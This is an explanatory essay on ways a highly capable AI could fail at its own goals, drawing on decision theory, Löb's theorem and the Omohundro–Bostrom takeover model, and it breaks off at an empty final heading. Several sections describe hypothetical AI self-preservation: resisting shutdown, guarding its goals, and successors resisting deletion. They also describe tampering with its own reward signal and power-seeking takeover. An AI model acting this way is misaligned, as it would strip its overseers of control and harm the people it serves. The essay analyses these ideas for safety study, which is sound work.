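# How a Highly Capable AI Could Fail to Achieve Its Goals

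## What does it mean for a capable AI to fail at its own goals?

A highly capable AI could fail to achieve its goals for many reasons. Its reasoning may be too limited for the problem, it may be unable to choose between actions or to learn, its goals may change, it may defeat itself, or it may behave inconsistently. Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI is instead about a system that has one wrong goal and pursues it well enough to harm people. The work on failure comes from decision theory, mathematical logic, the theory of ideal learning agents and, in the last few years, experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots.

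"Goal" has two senses in this work. An agent's *own goal* is what its choices actually aim at, and its *assigned goal* is the task that developers or users gave it. Suppose a city hands its waterworks to an AI agent with the assigned goal of providing enough safe water for everyone at a reasonable price. But the developers built an agent whose own goal is solely to deliver as many litres of clean water to the city as possible.

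This agent might drain the farms upstream and ruin the council's finances while deliveries climb every year. It would then achieve its own goal, but people would dislike that goal. Or it might keep switching between two reservoirs, never drawing on either long enough to fill the mains, and so fail at its own goal. Either way, the agent fails at its assigned goal, because the city does not get the affordable supply it asked for. The council cannot tell from that failure alone whether the agent also failed at its own goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates the difference with a satellite navigator. A driver who types in the wrong address gets good directions to the wrong place, whereas a navigator with its wires crossed will more likely not work at all.

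An agent can fail at its own goal only if that goal is something other than whatever its behaviour brings about. Otherwise, an agent that switches reservoirs all day has the goal of switching reservoirs and is achieving it. To say that an agent has failed, an observer therefore needs some evidence of the goal besides the result. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) touches on this when it says that an agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with the processes by which it decides. This is easy to check when the goal is written into the agent's code, but hard for a language model. Theorists therefore tend to discuss agents' own goals, which they can stipulate, while experimenters mostly measure success at goals they have assigned.

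### Expected utility, priors and discounting

Theorists usually express an own goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. For the water agent the number is litres. Since the agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it compares expected utilities: the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Say that the old pump will deliver 100 million litres tomorrow without fail. A new pump will deliver 130 million if it works and 20 million if it breaks down, and the agent gives it a 0.8 chance of working. In millions of litres:

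Old pump: 100

New pump: 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 20 = 104 + 4 = 108

The agent switches to the new pump. If it had put the chance at 0.7, the new pump would have scored 91 + 6 = 97, and the agent would have kept the old one. Only the agent's belief about that chance differs between the two cases; the pumps and the agent's values are the same. An agent can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still choose badly by its own standard because one of its beliefs is wrong.

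An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence, and Bayes' rule tells it how to revise them as evidence comes in. Evidence can eventually correct most priors, but not a prior of exactly zero. Under Bayes' rule, an agent that starts by giving zero probability to "new pumps work" will still give it zero after a thousand new pumps have worked.

Most of the water will be delivered in the future, and theorists commonly give later rewards less weight. For each step of delay, the agent multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.99 a day, a litre delivered 100 days from now counts for about 0.37 of a litre today. Small changes in the factor can change what an agent builds. Suppose building a new pipeline means losing 10 million litres of deliveries today but adds 1 million litres a day from tomorrow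 onwards, forever. At 0.99, the extra water is worth 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99 million litres in today's terms, so the agent builds the pipeline. At 0.9, it is worth only 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 million litres, so the agent does not build it.

Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined these parts into AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Its prior favours short programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. As observations arrive, AIXI discards the programs that contradict them and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the programs that remain. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to deal with infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. It is still useful as a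 standard, because if AIXI fails at something, more computing power alone will not fix the failure.

Any agent that people could build would be far from this ideal. A network of 300 valves, each open or shut, has about 2 × 10^90 possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no agent could compare them one by one. Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits on computation, knowledge or accuracy.

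### The takeover model

The takeover model competes with all accounts of failure. It holds that a capable AI with a wrong goal gains power over people because power helps with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the core of this model using the example of a robot that plays chess. The transcript of his short lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the reasoning in order, and the same reasoning applies to the waterworks with little change.

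An agent that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal of pumping water has a strong reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would let it pump more water every day afterwards. But a careless rewrite might alter its goal, so it has reason to study its own design and state its goal explicitly before it changes anything. It also has reason to remove its own inconsistencies. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles, burning fuel, without ever being better off by his own preferences. The agent will also protect its utility function, because a version of itself that also cared about electricity bills would deliver less water, which the present agent counts as a loss. It will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't pump water once it is off. And it will gather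 energy, matter and computing power, because these let it pump more water. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

Bostrom made the point more general in 2012 with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He disliked calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, file a tax return because it is a sensible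 means to other things, not because they have a drive to file one.

The argument may still apply to agents with modest goals. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and no better action is available. Discounting the future does not necessarily stop expansion either. An exponential discount reduces the present value of resources gained in the far future, but it also reduces the weight given to the future effort of acquiring them, so the balance stays roughly the same. Expansion can stop if the discount is so steep that investment is never worthwhile, as with the pipeline at 0.9. Bostrom also grants that an agent without easy ways to acquire and convert resources may not find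 the effort worthwhile, and that competition with equally powerful agents complicates matters in ways not fully understood.

Bostrom argued from these theses to catastrophe in his 2014 book. In the philosopher John Danaher's reconstruction for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the argument also requires two further claims. The first is that the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. The second is that humans consist of or rely on resources that such an AI could use for its own ends. For example, an agent that measures its success by the litres of water delivered to a city may be indifferent to whether the residents survive. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosophical critique, quotes Bostrom as calling existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating such a machine.

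Philosophers have criticized several steps in this argument. Sharadin, for example, argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. But the model also assumes a lot of competence, which matters more for an agent that might fail at its own goal.

### Five assumptions about the agent

| What the takeover model assumes | The water agent if the assumption is false |
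|---|---|
| Its preferences are consistent | It moves from reservoir A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and spends energy on every move |
| Its goal stays the same | Over a year of updates it comes to value low pumping costs, and deliveries fall |
| Its beliefs and planning are adequate | It is wrongly certain that new pumps do not work, and never tries one |
| Its goal concerns the world and not a signal | It sets the flow meter to the highest reading and lets the pipes run dry |
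| It sees itself correctly as part of the world | It closes a power station to save cooling water, and its own computers run on that station |

A theorist who describes a powerful AI failing at its own goal has to give up at least one of these assumptions. Omohundro and Bostrom defend some of them at length but barely defend others.

Omohundro's fullest argument is for consistency, and it rests on the expected utility theorem from economics. In his statement of it, an agent must behave as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, or it can be exploited into giving up resources for nothing it values. Market competition and natural selection tend to remove only the flaws that a rival is already exploiting, but an AI that can inspect its own design can look for every flaw and repair it, if the repair doesn't take too many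 resources. Bostrom is less sure. An agent with incoherent beliefs could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by its incoherence and saves itself some thinking. Bostrom seems to be right, although some inconsistencies do harm even when nobody exploits them. A traveller whose preferences keep him circling between three cities wastes fuel, and so has good reason to change them. Omohundro's argument shows that capable agents will tend to remove the harmful inconsistencies they can find, but not that they will become fully consistent.

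The assumption that an agent's goal is stable looks safer, since an agent that wants litres will judge any proposed change of goal by its effect on litres. Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions. Omohundro's are a peculiar utility function that refers to its own stored value, a utility function so large that storing all of it is wasteful, and a conflict in which an agent deters attackers by visibly acquiring a taste for revenge. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, and that other parties may have preferences about its goals which give it reason to change them. In all these cases, the agent decides on the change. The arguments for stability, including the theorem that later made the conditions for it exact, apply less well to changes imposed from outside, through further training or damage, which the agent has no chance to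 refuse. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), another commentary on the book, Bostrom supposes only that programmers *could* give a superintelligence final goals that are "dynamically stable and overwhelming", which does not show that such goals are likely.

The third assumption is nearly true by definition, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Yet he adds that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. This concession matters because an agent could be unmatched at hydraulics but bad at predicting what the council will do next, and whether it could then take over the city would depend on which of these skills its plan required. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, allows for limits in another way. He says that a sufficiently powerful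 system should come close to the best behaviour "for its level of resources", and should become more rational as its resources grow. How much this helps depends on whether more resources can remove the obstacle.

Omohundro describes a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its utility function is the number in that register, the robot can use a small subroutine to increase the count without playing chess. People call this wireheading, after the rats that pressed a lever wired to their pleasure centres and ignored food. Omohundro says the problem does not arise if the utility function refers to chess games in the world. That may be right about the agent he describes, but its builders still have to make the utility function refer to the world when the machine receives only readings from instruments.

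The last assumption is rarely argued for, perhaps because it seems so natural to people. The chess robot guards its plug because it understands that it needs power to play chess, but an agent need not understand this. AIXI is defined mathematically as an agent outside its environment that exchanges only actions and observations with it, so nothing in the definition distinguishes the agent's own hardware from other things it could break.

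### Benign and malignant failure

Bostrom's book separates malignant AI failures from benign ones. *Superintelligence 12* describes malignant failures as those that involve human extinction, in contrast to the many failures in which the AI doesn't do much. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines them more broadly as existential catastrophes, which include futures where people survive but humanity permanently loses its long-term potential. A malignant failure allows no second try, and it can happen only after developers have succeeded in building an agent of unprecedented competence.

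In Bostrom's main examples, the AI achieves its own goal. In what he calls perverse instantiation, the AI satisfies the goal as written, but in a way its programmers never had in mind. For example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. A smart enough AI would know that nobody meant this, but its goal is to produce smiles, and it would use its knowledge of what the programmers meant only to pursue that goal. In infrastructure profusion, an AI converts everything within reach into equipment for some harmless-sounding purpose, such as making paperclips or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. In the third type, mind crime, the AI harms conscious beings that it simulates inside its own computations.

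One of Bostrom's cases does not fit neatly into the table above. An agent given the goal of maximising its future reward signal may seize the signal and fix it at maximum. According to the IEET commentary, Bostrom expects such an AI to then take control of all available resources to serve the signal. A water agent of this type would leave the pipes dry and fortify the flow meter. If its own goal is the meter reading, it has achieved that goal and failed only at the assigned one. A goal about a signal therefore weakens the prediction that the agent will produce more and more water, but in Bostrom's view it does not make the agent safe.

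Whether a failure is benign or malignant depends on what happens to people, not on whether the agent falls short of its own goal or an assigned one. An agent that fails at its own goal will often do little, which makes the failure benign, but it can still cause harm. For example, an agent that disables itself by closing a power station also cuts off the hospital's power. Benign and malignant failures also differ in what can follow them. After a benign failure, the developers are still there to repair the fault and run the system again, so a series of harmless breakdowns may end in an agent that works.

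### Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue

A powerful AI might also break down after it has taken over. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) calls this late-stage halting and discusses it in the last part of the survey. In these scenarios, the AI has already become a "singleton", an agent with no serious rival on Earth, and then stops, loops forever, or disintegrates. The survey lists possibilities and leaves their relative probabilities to future work, saying only that late-stage halting "seems to be a low-probability event".

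Some of the failures on the list are ordinary engineering problems on a very large scale. Radioactive decay could flip one bit in the description of the AI's goal. An AI that rewrites its own code may introduce new bugs with every version, and may lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. Its first programmers may have left an error that appears only at a very late stage. Testing gets harder as the system grows, because the number of possible internal states multiplies, and the AI may eventually be unable to predict its own behaviour. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that a superhuman AI might design ways to recover from most of these problems, such as a "safe mode".

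A second group of faults arises between the parts of one AI. Subgoals may turn into subagents that compete for resources. In the waterworks, a purification unit and a pumping unit might each deprive the other of power. An AI that creates and tests a successor may find that the successor resists deletion. In an AI spread across a galaxy, distant parts could rebel before any order from the centre reached them. Self-copying code could also spread inside the system like a virus. The catalogue gives a real precedent for this last fault in Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that modified its own rules. By Turchin and Denkenberger's account, a self-replicating rule killed it, and another rule tampered with its internal measure of success. Eurisko shows that such faults occur, but it was a small research program, and a system able to run the world might catch them.

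The paper introduces halting with Alan Turing's halting problem, and concludes that nobody, including the AI, can predict whether or when an AI will halt. Turing's theorem is weaker. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program stops or runs forever, and for a simple control loop the proof is easy. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence will halt. At most, it implies that there may be no proof of whether a complicated one will.

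A capable AI could fail because of "philosophical landmines", ideas that could make it halt, loop or turn dangerous once it thinks of them. It might conclude that no goal follows from facts about the world, decide that its own goal is therefore arbitrary, and stop. Its goals might contradict each other. It might be unable to prove important things about its future versions, because of limits on what a formal system can prove about itself. It might reason that the universe will end and no goal can last, or that the universe already contains infinite value, so no action changes the total. It might decide that it lives in a simulation and try to please the simulation's owners instead, or begin to doubt that it exists.

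The landmine about arbitrary goals is less convincing than it first appears. *A Map*, Turchin's earlier draft of the catalogue, says that the thought that goals are arbitrary does not stop humans because pain, instinct and emotion move them to act, and logic cannot reach these. It says that an AI with access to its own source code lacks this protection and could simplify its goal down to nothing. But a utility function does for a machine what pain and instinct do for a person. The water agent's program ranks actions by litres, with no need for a proof that litres matter, and by that ranking deleting the goal is one of the worst actions available. The thought could stop only an agent designed to justify a goal before acting on it, and Turchin and Denkenberger do say that the danger is greatest for designs that can modify their goals. The entries about infinite value and about proof are harder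 to dismiss because they apply even to an agent that keeps its goal. If the universe already contains an infinite amount of what the agent values, adding 100 million litres leaves the total unchanged, and an agent that ranks actions by that total has no reason to turn on the pump.

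## Can limits on computation, prediction and proof hold it back?

Some limits on beliefs and plans would apply to any machine, however well designed, and any of them could make an agent fail at its own goal. Looking further ahead takes exponentially more computation. Forecasts of some systems go wrong within weeks, whoever makes them. And an agent that relies on proof cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable. The takeover model leaves out these limits by assuming that an agent's beliefs and plans are good enough for whatever it attempts.

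### Looking ahead

Suppose the water agent has 30 options at each step, such as which pump to start or which valve to open, and compares every possible plan. There are 30 plans of one step, 900 of two steps and 27,000 of three. If the agent has b options per step and can check N plans, the number of steps it can look ahead is:

d = log N ÷ log b

If each step of a plan has 30 options, a machine that checks a trillion plans a second would take about ten minutes to check every ten-step plan, six days for twelve steps and about 11 billion years for twenty. With 1,000 times the computation, it could check plans about two steps longer in the same time (log 1,000 ÷ log 30 ≈ 2).

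Faster computers barely change this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. The figure combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, which would give the water agent fewer than seven extra steps.

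According to the same report, giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come from searching more selectively. Programs use rules of thumb to discard most options, simplified models to shrink the problem, and learned estimates of how good a position is so that they can stop searching early. A good rule of thumb reduces b in the formula. If the water agent can dismiss 27 of its 30 options immediately, a thousandfold increase in computation lets it plan about six more steps ahead (log 1,000 ÷ log 3). It can also plan in larger units, treating "repair the northern main" as one step instead of 200 valve operations. But a rule of thumb may discard the best option, and the agent may never notice because it doesn't examine the plans that begin with that option.

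Recent work in mathematics shows what selective search can achieve. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so no computer could find a long proof by trying them all. Yet Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They count computational complexity among the limits on a superintelligence, but add that the known bounds often describe the worst case and that approximate solutions often need far less computation. The exponential formula therefore limits exhaustive planning much more than it limits planning in general. An agent that plans selectively usually can't be sure it has found the best plan, but it can still succeed with one that delivers 98% of the possible litres.

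### Forecasting chaotic systems

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every T days. If e is the error in today's measurements and E is the largest error the agent can tolerate, the forecast stays useful for this many days:

t = T × log₂(E ÷ e)

If errors double every two days and the agent can tolerate an error 128 times larger than its starting error, its forecast lasts seven doublings, or 14 days. Measuring everything a thousand times more precisely adds 2 × log₂ 1,000 days, or about 20, which extends the forecast to about 34 days. To forecast a full year, the agent would need a starting error about 10^55 times smaller than the error it can tolerate, which is far beyond the precision of any instrument.

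Clever algorithms help less here than in search, because the forecast depends on details that nobody measured and that reasoning cannot recover. Genewein and colleagues list incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of measurements among the fundamental limits on what a superintelligence could predict and control. They add that experiments have to run in real time on systems that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as the weather, living organisms, economies and societies.

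This matters most when the agent needs a long forecast. The water agent can't know whether it will rain on a particular day next spring, but it can look at past springs and build a reservoir that would have coped with nearly all of them. It can also keep measuring and correct its settings every morning, so that its errors grow by a factor of only about 1.4 between corrections. An agent can't rely on corrections if its plan has to work the first time. For example, an agent that tries to seize the waterworks from the council may not get a second attempt if it misjudges how the council will respond.

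### Can an agent improve its predictions by rewriting itself?

Bostrom's argument about superintelligence leans on the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself more intelligent. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replied that an agent can't add much to its predictive power through self-modification alone. He started from Bostrom's own model, in which the growth of intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement:

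dI/dt = O ÷ R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort (Bostrom's "optimization power") and R is the resistance ("recalcitrance"). If the system works on itself, O rises with I. If R also stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But R might rise too, for instance because the system finds the easy improvements first. Suppose O is 2I. With R fixed at 1, the growth rate is 2 when I is 1, 20 when I is 10, and 200 when I is 100. With R equal to 1 + I, the rates are 1, 1.8 and 1.98, and the rate never reaches 2, so intelligence keeps growing but doesn't explode.

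To find out which case is more realistic, Benthall looked at prediction, because so many other skills depend on it. He modelled the agent as a Bayesian reasoner, which can improve its predictions in only four ways:

| What the agent improves | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | It cannot do better than an exact application of Bayes' rule |
| Speed of its calculations | Its hardware sets a maximum |
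| Its prior | It has no intelligent way to change its prior, since whatever it learns from data is by definition not part of the prior |
| Its data | No known limit, but it has to interact with the world to get more |

Rewriting its own code can only make an agent more accurate or faster, and both improvements have a limit. To improve further, the agent needs more data or better hardware.

These ceilings exist, but Benthall doesn't show that any system is close to them. Genewein and colleagues report that for about a decade, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three every year. Over ten years, that is a factor of nearly 60,000 without any change in hardware. Human researchers found most of these improvements, but an AI that does similar research could presumably find more. Benthall's point about priors also depends on a strict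 definition. An agent that designs a successor can use everything it has learned to decide what the successor will assume at the start. By that definition, the successor's better prior comes from data, but the designer may have had that data for years without making full use of it.

Benthall says his analysis is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, and he recommends worrying about access to data and hardware instead. He is probably right that an AI sealed inside one computer couldn't improve its predictions forever just by thinking. But his analysis partly supports the takeover model for an agent that can act in the world. If the water agent can't predict demand any better by rewriting its code, it has more reason to acquire sensors, computers and the city's records.

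### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

A cautious designer might demand proof that a rewritten agent will still pursue its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a program that follows its current policy while it searches for a replacement and a proof that the replacement will achieve higher utility. It switches only when it finds both.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) identified a problem with relying on proof in this way. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve others, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward design.

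Let T be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". Löb's theorem is then:

If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only when it can also prove P. For example, if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. If T is consistent, it therefore can't prove □P → P for every P, which would amount to proving that its own proofs are reliable.

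Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action achieves its goal, G. A considers building agent B, which is cleverer but follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. A must prove in T that building B achieves G.
2. Because B is cleverer, A can't predict what B will do. A knows only that B will take an action if T proves that the action achieves G.
3. A therefore has to prove a general statement: for any action B might take, if T proves that the action achieves G, then it does achieve G.
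4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular action only if T also proves outright that the action achieves G. For many possible actions no such proof exists, so A can't prove the general statement.
5. A could examine B's possible actions one at a time and look for the proofs itself, but that is the work it wanted B to do.

So A cannot license B, even though B follows the same rule as A. A could license a successor that uses a weaker system. If A reasons in T plus the axiom "everything T proves is true", it can trust a successor that reasons in T alone. But that successor can only trust one that uses a still weaker system. If each generation gives up one added axiom, a line of agents that starts with 100 of them will run out after 100 generations.

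The obstacle depends on the demand for proof. An agent willing to build B because B would *very probably* achieve G would not get stuck at step 3. Most ways around the obstacle relax this demand or limit what the agents may do.

### Ways round the obstacle

One proposal is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the first agent then only has to judge particular conclusions, rather than trust in advance everything the successor might conclude. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. This solves the logical problem, but the less capable agent still has to decide every action.

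*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes what an agent believes about its own beliefs. Löb's theorem requires, among other conditions, that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. If an agent sometimes lacks this second belief, the theorem no longer follows. This removes the obstacle to trusting a successor, but the agent still needs a reason to trust it.

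Probabilistic reasoning is a more promising solution. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for it. Self-reference still causes trouble, as in the sentence S, "This agent gives S a probability below 0.5". If the agent knows it gives S a probability below 0.5, then S is true and should get a probability of 1. If the agent knows it gives S a probability above 0.5, then S is false and should get a probability of 0.

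In 2013, Paul Christiano and others found a consistent answer, known as probabilistic reflection. The agent gives S a probability of exactly 0.5. It can be certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 0.5, but not that it is exactly 0.5. An agent can therefore know its own beliefs to any desired precision without contradicting itself. This lets it reason about its own judgement, but does not yet give it a method for approving successors. Demski and colleagues note that a computer could not feasibly run the system.

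Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, is closer to a usable method of reasoning. Standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the agent should be certain whether the billionth digit of pi is a 7. A real agent can be unsure because it hasn't done the calculation. A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements. It adjusts the prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its beliefs about mathematics and about its own future beliefs become more reasonable over time. But its early beliefs can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues say the framework doesn't yet support the kind of decision-making they want.

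The paper itself proves a more direct result about self-trust. Its agents use updateless decision theory: they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what situation they were in. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged. It needs to know the rule by which it will make its future choices, but it doesn't have to predict the choices themselves. The assumptions are strong, however. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how good its future choice will be, or overestimate it, which the paper compares to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The result explains why an agent might not modify itself, but approving a much smarter successor is a harder problem.

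In practice, developers test self-modifying systems instead of waiting for proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this type favoured the versions that scored highest on programming tests, assuming these would also produce the best successors. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, and proposed judging an agent by its descendants' scores instead.

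Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent an AI from improving itself, but makes it harder for the AI to be certain that the improvement is safe. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the agent's goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites. Even a formal proof wouldn't remove every risk. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues, any proof about a goal in the outside world depends on an assumed prior. For example, a proof that a new controller will deliver more water is a proof about a model of the pipes, and the model may be wrong.

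### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that is only trying to make a simple choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own source code and the code of the world it is in, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. It decides as follows:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
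2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the design looks safe because taking the $5 never pays more. The reason is this statement, P: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

If there is a proof of P, the agent will find it, conclude that the $5 is better, and take the $5. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in formal logic an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this because it knows its own code. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove this can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

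Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent hasn't made a logical mistake, so thinking for longer won't fix the problem. It goes wrong by treating P as information about what the $10 would be worth, when the second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. In the same way, the water agent might prove that starting a new pump would cut deliveries to zero, only because it never starts the pump.

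An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating what to expect if it does requires dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is nearly certain that it will go left. It believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to come with the other bad effects of that damage. An agent that always goes left for this reason is reasoning badly.

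Another possible repair is for the agent to look for short proofs first and compare the payoffs it finds. In this simple world it would take the $10, because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10. But in a more complicated world, the valid proof can be much longer while the spurious one stays short.

Another fix is to make the agent sometimes choose at random, so that it learns from experience what the $10 is worth. This often works, as long as the agent can't predict when it will choose randomly. But an action can have different effects as a habit than as a random choice. An agent might apply to be a security guard with an employer who can read its code. It might get away with one unpredictable theft, but the employer won't hire it if its policy is to steal. If the agent learned only from its random thefts, it would wrongly conclude that stealing is a good policy.

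Refusing to trust proofs about one's own actions can also cause problems. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) asks what an agent should do if it sees a proof that it will take a certain action. An agent that goes along with the proof is vulnerable to spurious proofs, while one that is prepared to defy it faces the "troll bridge" problem. In a common version, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it while the agent's logic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing is fatal. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing is fatal, crossing is fatal. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing is fatal, and it stays off a bridge that would have been safe to cross.

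Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a good general account of how an agent that is part of the world should reason about actions it won't take. The examples don't show that advanced AI systems will turn down the larger sum, and Demski and Garrabrant say explicitly that this is not their worry. People take the $10 without such an account, and an AI might too.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Two such agents can predict each other consistently, even though each one's prediction has to take the other's into account. Over time, each agent's behaviour becomes close to the best available according to its own beliefs. But its beliefs about actions it never takes could still be wrong, and a real computer could at most approximate these agents.

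### Does an AI only need to beat its rivals?

People face these limits too, so an AI doesn't need perfect plans or forecasts to take over, only better ones than its rivals have. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without searching every possible game. As Benthall presents it, Bostrom's claim is that an AI would gain a decisive advantage if it were intelligent enough *relative* to other intelligent systems.

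None of the limits on search, prediction and proof excludes a superintelligence, which is a good reason to doubt that they rule out a takeover. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AIs working together. An AI can think faster as computers improve, hold more in its working memory, make exact copies of itself and share what each copy learns.

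But the same formulas show that computation alone can put an AI only so far ahead. With 30 options per step, an AI with a thousand times more computing power than its rival can search only about two steps further if both search exhaustively. That may be enough to win a game of chess but may not be enough to outmanoeuvre a government. To get much further ahead, the AI needs better rules of thumb, and it may need new data and experiments to find them. Thousands of copies of the AI can run thousands of experiments at once, but they can't finish a two-year crop trial in a month. The AI's rivals may also have capable AIs.

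An AI can also outwit its rivals and still fall far short of its goal. If the water agent wants to deliver as many litres as possible over the next 50 years, it has to build reservoirs where rain will fall. Even if it outwits the council every time and forecasts rain better than anyone else, it may still choose the wrong valley.

An AI that predicts better than any human may still not predict well enough for a takeover plan to succeed. Suppose a plan depends on 20 independent predictions about how people will behave, and fails if any of them is wrong. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, the plan has only a 36% chance of success. At 99% accuracy, the chance rises to 82%. The AI could improve its odds by choosing a plan that it can correct along the way, or one that works whatever people do. It could also gather money, computers and allies before committing to a plan, since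 these would be useful in many possible futures. Poor foresight can therefore give an AI more reason to seek power, as well as making its plans more likely to fail.

It is hard to say which effect would matter more. Genewein and colleagues admit that although many of the limits on a superintelligence are well understood, it is hard to tell from them whether it could do something specific, such as cure ageing. It is also hard to tell whether an AI could take over the world, because nobody knows how many steps ahead it would need to plan or how accurately it would need to predict human behaviour.

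## Could it find no basis for choosing between actions?

An agent that maximises expected utility can choose between actions only if each action has an expected utility, and for some goals this number doesn't exist. The agent can then fail at its own goal even if its logic is perfect, its computing power is unlimited and it never doubts that the goal is worth pursuing. The takeover model doesn't cover this case because the agent in it can tell which actions serve its goal better.

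### Sums with no finite value

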